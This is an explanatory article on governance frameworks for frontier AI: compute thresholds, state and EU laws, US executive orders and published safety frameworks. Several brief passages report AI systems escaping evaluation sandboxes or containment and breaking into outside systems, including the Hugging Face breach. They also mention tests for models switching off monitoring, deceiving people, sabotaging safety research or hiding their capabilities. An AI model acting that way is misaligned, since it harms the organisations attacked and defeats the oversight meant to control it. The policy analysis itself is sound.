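# Governance frameworks for frontier AI models and their adaptation to more capable systems

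## What a governance framework for frontier AI is

Governance frameworks for frontier AI are the laws, executive orders, codes and agreements that place duties on the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. Almost all of them date from 2023 or later. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes, while the United States federal government has relied on executive orders and agreements with companies. These frameworks regulate how a model is developed more than how it is used. Frontier laws mainly address harms on the scale of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Other laws cover an employer that screens job applicants with discriminatory software.

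### Models, training and compute

A general-purpose model is a single AI model that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract and debugging a program, without being built specially for any of them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, but any such count is out of date within months. The company that trains a model and makes it available is its developer, which the EU's AI Act calls a "provider".

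A model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, which together determine its output for a given input. Training sets their values. In the first stage, pretraining, software gives the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and program code, and the model predicts each next token. After every batch, the software measures the prediction error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

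After pretraining, a model encodes a lot of information but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a mechanical check such as whether a program passes its tests. Much of current models' skill at long, multi-step work comes from this later training.

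Much of the difficulty of regulating frontier models arises because developers do not choose a model's abilities one by one. They choose the data, the size of the model and the graders, and they learn about some of the resulting abilities only by testing the finished model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sexton compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. For pretraining there is a common rule of thumb:

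compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in the American state laws, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it from the hardware plan before training starts. But it is only a proxy for ability, and Maldonado thinks the legal thresholds have no strong technical basis.

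The more direct measure is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To test whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, testers build a replica network with known weaknesses, give the model a command line and a time limit, and count how often it reaches a planted file. Ten successes in fifty runs show that the model can do it, but zero successes don't prove that it can't, because better tools, more time or a better-worded instruction might have let it succeed. A test of tendencies checks whether the model does things nobody asked for, such as switching off the software that monitors it.

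Evaluations can also lead to security breaches. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases, all disclosed by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

### Four questions

One can describe any governance framework by which developers and models it covers, what those developers must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they don't.

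Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 answers all four questions. According to Wilson Sonsini's summary, most of its duties apply to developers above set levels of training compute and revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a written policy for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from their models. An independent auditor checks them every year. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalties are the weakest part, since the largest for a single violation is 0.6 percent of the $500 million annual revenue threshold.

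The same questions have quite different answers for the US executive order of 2 June 2026, which covers models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates after a classified test. Developers of those models may give the government early access, but the order doesn't require it, so a developer that declines faces no consequences. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, so it is fairly specific about conduct but leaves the fourth question unanswered.

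### Binding law, voluntary agreement, company policy

Governance frameworks for frontier AI take three forms. California's SB 53 is binding law. It applies to every developer that meets its definitions, whether or not the developer agrees, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The September accord is a voluntary agreement and applies only to its signatories. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is company policy, so Anthropic can change it. It requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches specified levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds.

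The main objection to voluntary agreements is that they leave developers' incentives unchanged. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who argues that developers race each other while the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions, and that only liability and regulation would change this. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as balancing regulation against the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Both could be right. The article also reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to, so the accord probably changed little, at least for those steps.

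Another weakness is that only five of the seven developers on Sexton's list signed the accord. Mistral and DeepSeek did not. Mistral signed a later declaration in Paris, but DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI did not.

The boundaries between the three kinds are not firm. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, which makes company policy enforceable. Voluntary arrangements could also become binding. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps might later become law. According to an analysis published on Mondaq, participation under the June order may prove nearly mandatory in practice, because staying out would hurt a company's reputation and might bring national security scrutiny. That was a forecast made soon after the signing, and nothing in the order's text provides for such pressure.

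### From the 2023 order to the state laws

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers training models using more than 10^26 operations, a level that no model on the market had then reached. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order that, according to Alston & Bird, directed agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI development.

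The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which supervises these models through its AI Office, gained the power to fine their providers on 2 August 2026.

With no federal statute, American states began to write their own laws. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures.

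New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. The amendments also gave rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which also follows the Californian model but includes the first audit requirement in any American state AI law.

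### Claude Mythos and the change in federal policy

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had mostly tried to speed up the development of frontier AI. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software weaknesses without human help. Anthropic restricted access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

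Federal policy changed within weeks. In early May the Commerce Department, whose testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. On 21 May the White House withdrew a draft executive order. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the president reportedly feared that it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. On 2 June he signed a milder version, which shortened the period of government access to models before release.

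The analysis on Mondaq names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst for the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order mentions no model, so the link is an inference, but the contents support it. Nearly every provision concerns computer security, and the test for designating a model measures only cyber capabilities. Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, with the Commerce Department in a consulting role.

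Mythos did not lead the administration to regulate. Under the order, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing licensing or any mandatory approval before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) interprets the order as a continuation of the 2023 voluntary commitments, now directed at national security. The order has less legal force than Biden's, which sought to make reporting mandatory. The resulting framework is also hard for outsiders to examine. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by 4 August the White House was reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and had no plans to publish it.

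The September accord took the same approach, after a summer in which several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation the official response to those failures. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start".

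### The adaptation problem

Legislators and officials write rules for the AI systems they know, but the rules also apply to later systems. This can cause problems even when a government acts fast. The June order tests for cyber ability because Mythos made that danger visible, so a later model that was dangerous in biology would escape designation, however capable it was. Slower rules can be outdated before they apply. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, but it first applies in January 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced every model the legislators had in mind. The gap between rules and systems may widen because AI systems now help build their successors; Sexton cites two AI products with code written almost entirely by AI. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House task force report on AI had already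 been "rendered obsolete", partly by technological advance. By early December, Congress had enacted none of the major frontier AI bills.

The table shows the main European and American frameworks and the Paris declaration as of that date. Of the four statutes, only the EU's and California's already apply to developers. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments among its signatories, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

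| Framework | Jurisdiction | Legal force | Date of effect | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order 14110 | United States (federal) | Binding on agencies; revoked | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | None since revocation |
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Union | Binding law | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
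| SB 53 | California | Binding law | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York | Binding law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Binding law, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | State attorney general |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | United States (federal) | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | 2 June 2026 | None for developers; the NSA designates models |
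| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | United States; six companies | Voluntary | 29 September 2026 | None announced |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Voluntary | 9 November 2026 | None |

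## How laws decide which models and companies are covered

Thousands of companies train or adapt AI models, and legislators write frontier laws for a handful of them. Defining coverage too narrowly can let a dangerous model reach the public without any safety duties, while defining it too broadly makes start-ups pay for compliance work that makes sense only for the largest laboratories and uses up regulators' limited time on models that pose little danger.

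Most of these laws bind only developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts SB 53 and RAISE with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors. Governments decide which developers to cover based on the compute used to develop a model, its abilities relative to the most advanced models, its score on an official benchmark, or the size of the company.

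### Training compute

The EU and the American states both count training operations, but their lines are a factor of ten apart and have different legal effects.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have these capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and a model below the threshold can still be classified as having systemic risk on other grounds.

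California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or ...", according to a summary in the National Law Review. New York's amended RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act use the same figure. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's definition however capable it is. The legislature chose this result by amending the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, according to California Assembly analysts. The analysts also list an amendment that removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

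A company can come under SB 53 before it has finished training a model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and compute that the person "intends to use" counts towards the total. A company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the day the run starts. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25-operation threshold or of learning that it will cross it.

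### Capability compared with the most advanced models

The AI Act treats compute as evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

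The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission must consider, including benchmark results, the number of parameters and the model's reach in the EU market. The act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market, so a cheap and popular model of moderate ability could in principle qualify.

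Under a relative definition, the standard rises as leading developers release better models, without anyone amending the law. But some dangers don't depend on a model being ahead of others. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. By 2028 that ability may be ordinary, and a new model with exactly that ability would no longer match the most advanced ones. It would be as dangerous as before unless defences had improved. The fixed compute presumption might still cover the model, but only if its training took enough operations.

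The AI Act also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, which affects whether it covers models that companies use internally.

### A classified cyber benchmark

Section 3(a) of the White House order of June 2026 directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself gives no numerical threshold. Before designating a model, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director and other officials.

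This test measures a dangerous ability directly, so it still works as training gets cheaper. A small model that could break into a hospital's network would qualify as readily as a huge one. Keeping the tasks secret also helps, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them.

This makes coverage less predictable, because a company can't look up the NSA's threshold in advance as it can a compute threshold. The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, but officials can answer with confidence only once there is a working model to test. Outsiders also can't check whether two similar models received the same treatment.

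### Company size

SB 53 sorts covered developers into two tiers by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but large developers have the heaviest duties. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold.

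The heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and compute tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue has no duties as a frontier developer if none of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If one of its models was, the company becomes a large frontier developer, but its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. The company could release a more efficient model with the same abilities, trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, and the framework would not have to cover it.

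Revenue also lags behind a company's ability to train advanced models. A start-up might raise $3 billion from investors and train one of the best models in the world before it has sold much. Under SB 53, it would have the lighter duties until the year after its sales passed $500 million.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes deciding which companies are covered by how much they spend. In its sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This would cover a start-up with $3 billion to spend and no sales. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a legislature might count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures.

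Their larger proposal is to regulate companies instead of models. They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts from the individual product, which suits an industry where development is slow and a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

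Several of their examples have little to do with any single model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. In another case, a developer owns both a powerful autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Each might look acceptable alone, but using them together is dangerous. A law that applies to the company can require it to manage all of these risks, which a law that applies model by model can miss.

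I think this is the best argument for a company test, but the spending trigger has a gap of its own.

The trigger depends on frontier development staying expensive. If a later company could build an equally dangerous model for $50 million, that spending would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the finding.

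### The case for compute

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. Under section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, the department must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute appears to do well on all three criteria. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and that many capabilities, such as automated hacking, are dangerous in the wrong hands.

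Another advantage of compute thresholds over tests of dangerous ability is that a developer can't avoid them by declining to run an evaluation. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose compute triggers, but they warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. Such properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

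### Counting the operations

Training compute is easy to estimate for a simple pretraining run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. If reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10^25, the total is 8 × 10^25. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, but this total is still below California's threshold.

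Now suppose the developer first used another model of the same size to generate 25 trillion tokens of synthetic training data, then discarded most of it. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the data took 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If these count as training, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the model is covered. A recital of the AI Act expressly includes synthetic data generation in training compute. SB 53's definition doesn't mention it, so a Californian regulator could reasonably decide either way.

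Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. They note that a model that keeps learning after release has no obvious end to its training. If states set different rules, the same model could be covered in one state and not in another, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them under the threshold.

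The operation count also depends on numerical precision. Chips perform more operations per second when they work with shorter, less precise numbers. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, 8-bit operations run 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53's definition counts both kinds equally, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training could record several times as many operations in the same time on the same chips.

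Developers can still predict most of their training compute, though less reliably than a few years ago. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that training after pretraining once used about 1 percent of total compute, and that industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent by mid-2025. Reinforcement learning is also easy to extend while a model keeps improving. A developer that has used 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining will cross California's threshold if later training adds more than 11 percent. It may not know at the start whether this will happen, and it can choose to stop just below the threshold.

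Outside verification has worked worst, because developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and outsiders have to estimate it from prices, speeds and likely hardware. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. In December 2026 he lowered his estimate after Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models had used much less compute than outsiders thought. Regulators could do better if they were given access to a developer's records.

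### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, so the models were not below 10^26 merely because Anthropic had left out the later stages of training.

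This is strong evidence against the 10^26 threshold as a definition of the frontier, because some of the most capable models of 2026 fell outside the laws meant for such models. It is weaker evidence that compute no longer matters. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

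IT Home, a Chinese technology outlet, reported McCandlish's regulatory conclusion the next day in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but outsiders can't compare the companies' efficiency while the others keep their figures secret.

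McCandlish also argued that regulation did not cover a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because of the 10^26 compute threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the site, and that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The reporting threshold depends on the kind of harm as well as on the model, so compute may only partly explain why the breach was not covered.

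### How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The paper estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

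If an ability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the same ability will take C / g^t operations after t years. The table starts from 10^26 operations and also shows a slower rate, because any estimate of g is uncertain.

| Years later | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
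| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

An ability that took 10^26 operations to train could be reached with less than the European threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months at the faster rate, or about 25 months at the slower rate. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would therefore keep models at any given level of ability covered for about one to two years longer before legislators faced the same problem again.

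These figures describe what an efficient developer could do, but many of the best methods are trade secrets that a small company may need years to learn. Developers also tend to put their savings into more capable models instead of cheaper ones, so the newest models can stay near or above the threshold while models with last year's abilities drop below it. Those older abilities still matter for a law about catastrophic harm. If a model could help someone attack a power grid last year, a model with the same skill can do so this year, and more people can afford to train one.

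A jump in capability can also come from a new method, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2024 example. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. They think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Models like these also do better when they have more time to think, and counting training operations doesn't measure that gain.

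### Too strict and too loose

Although efficient models fall below the compute threshold, a growing number of ordinary ones will exceed it as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs. The research group Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. It warns that it probably undercounts the models above a threshold as that threshold falls behind the frontier, because less notable models get less public documentation. It concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

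In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) made a similar forecast for an earlier date. They estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

Epoch AI's projection is a reason to raise the compute threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to lower it. Both reasons arise because compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability. No single threshold can solve this, because a higher one would exclude more of the mediocre models but also more of the capable models that were trained efficiently, and a lower one would include more of both.

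In October 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. He wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later Anthropic's disclosure showed that this figure was at least ten times too high for most of its own 2026 models. The correction does not affect Sacks's concern about small companies, which depends on how many of them will pass 10^25 and what the law would then require.

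How serious the over-inclusion is depends on the law's purpose. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a competent developer using 10^26 operations in 2030 would get results that would have taken about 1.3 × 10^29 in 2026. Its model might be far behind the best of 2030 and still much more capable than anything the drafters of SB 53 had seen. A legislature that wants to monitor only the leading developers would exclude that model, but one that wants to prevent mass casualties might cover it unless defences had also improved. Four more years of sixfold gains is a bold assumption, but the point holds at slower rates.

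### Three constructed models

Three invented cases show where the definitions disagree.

The efficient model, from the counting example, took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and used no synthetic data. It is among the best in the world, and its developer has $20 billion in revenue and spends several billion on research. The mediocre model took 2 × 10^26 operations because its developer used poor data and old methods. That developer has $40 million in revenue and has spent $400 million of its investors' money.

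The third is a distilled model, a small "student" trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" to acquire some of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the computation. In this example, a small company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion ordinary tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. It then uses the efficient model as the teacher to write 1 trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes 10^24 operations, and trains the student on them, which takes another 1.8 × 10^23. The total, including the teacher's writing, is about 3 × 10^24 operations.

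| Test | Efficient model, rich company | Mediocre model, small company | Distilled model, small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption, above 10^25 | Covered | Covered, unless the provider rebuts it | Not covered |
| State compute line, above 10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU capability test | Covered | Not covered on ability alone | Covered only if it matches the best models or the Commission designates it |
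| NSA cyber benchmark | Covered if its cyber score is high enough | Probably not covered | Covered if enough of the teacher's cyber skill carried over |
| SB 53 revenue test, above $500 million | Company is large enough, but the compute line excludes the model | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, above $1 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The state laws decide the first two cases wrongly, excluding one of the world's best models and covering a mediocre one, though with lighter duties for its small developer. The EU's rules initially cover both but let the mediocre model's provider seek an exemption. A spending test would also produce a sensible result, covering only the better model.

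The distilled model is the hardest to cover. If the rich company had made it, a law aimed at companies would have covered it along with everything else the company does. When an outsider makes it, only the EU's capability test and the NSA benchmark can cover it, and even then the June order places no duties on its developer.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 extended the definition of a frontier model to one that a developer produced by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. This clause wouldn't have covered the student in this example, because its teacher, at 8 × 10^25 operations, wasn't a frontier model under the act. The student's compute would probably also have cost less than $5 million.

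A law could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's. But AI-written text is now all over the web, and almost every new model trains on some of it, so the rule would need to apply only above some minimum amount of such text. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar difficulty with automated AI research. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, a legislature would have to decide whether the new model is covered too, and for how many generations of models that coverage continues.

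### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use evaluations and other evidence to decide what each developer must do. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology and the market change.

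This answers the complaint about over-inclusion fairly well. If crossing the threshold means only that a company must notify a regulator and submit to some tests, the developer of the mediocre model faces a modest burden and can then leave the system. It doesn't help with models that should be covered but fall below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage unless regulators have some other way to find them.

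One remedy is to combine a low compute threshold with a test of company size, as Anthropic does in recommending a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This would cover the efficient model and exclude the mediocre one, but it would still not cover the distilled model. It would also meet much of Sacks's objection if the final law defined "large" strictly.

Another option is a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. They forecast that it would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number that a small agency could handle. But the model with the largest training run may not be the most capable. If someone trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and a capable model trained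 efficiently with less compute than that would no longer be covered. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may be keeping secret.

Nesov defends compute thresholds on more basic grounds. He guesses that training Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that new methods have since made training about three times as efficient. A developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. If that is right, the most dangerous abilities will require a great deal of compute when they first appear, and a threshold can give regulators some warning, even if developers can reproduce those abilities with less compute within a year or two.

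Californian officials are still working out which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this among the choices that the state has to make at the start. Eight days later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would keep the law from missing models but would again burden small firms, so the legislature would probably have to scale the duties to the risk.

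The EU's power to designate individual models is the only binding rule among these that could cover the distilled model without also covering thousands of others. A small company has no duty to report a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, so the Commission would have to learn about the model from its scientific panel, outside researchers or an incident before designating it.

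## Duties to publish a safety framework and follow it

Large developers covered by the three American state laws write most of the rules they must follow. Each developer must write and publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model. The state can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, but none of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model. Brookings describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability, and notes that the state chose transparency over restrictions on capabilities.

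### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, grouping safeguards into sets called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies over the following eight months.

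Governments then encouraged other companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

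In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that some still reported too little to protect the public. It therefore made publication compulsory. It did not require the promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, so that promise binds a developer only if its own framework includes it. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

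### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is a rule that a developer must put safeguard Y in place before releasing a model that can do X. Suppose X is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer might test this with 50 attempts on a replica network and set the threshold at five successes. If a model succeeds at least five times, the developer applies Y, which might mean selling access only to vetted customers and running a monitor that blocks attacks. The developer pays outsiders to try to get past the monitor, and its managers review the results before deciding whether to release the model.

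The choice of five successes is partly arbitrary, and chance affects the result. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would average five successes in 50 attempts but would succeed four or fewer times in about 43 percent of such tests. A careful developer would therefore run more attempts or set the trigger below the success rate that worries it.

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have applied those safeguards before deployment.

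OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project thought the framework required extra safeguards for any model with high cyber capability. OpenAI said they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. Both agreed that the model had high cyber capability, so the dispute depends on the framework's wording and on the model's autonomy, which OpenAI assesses itself.

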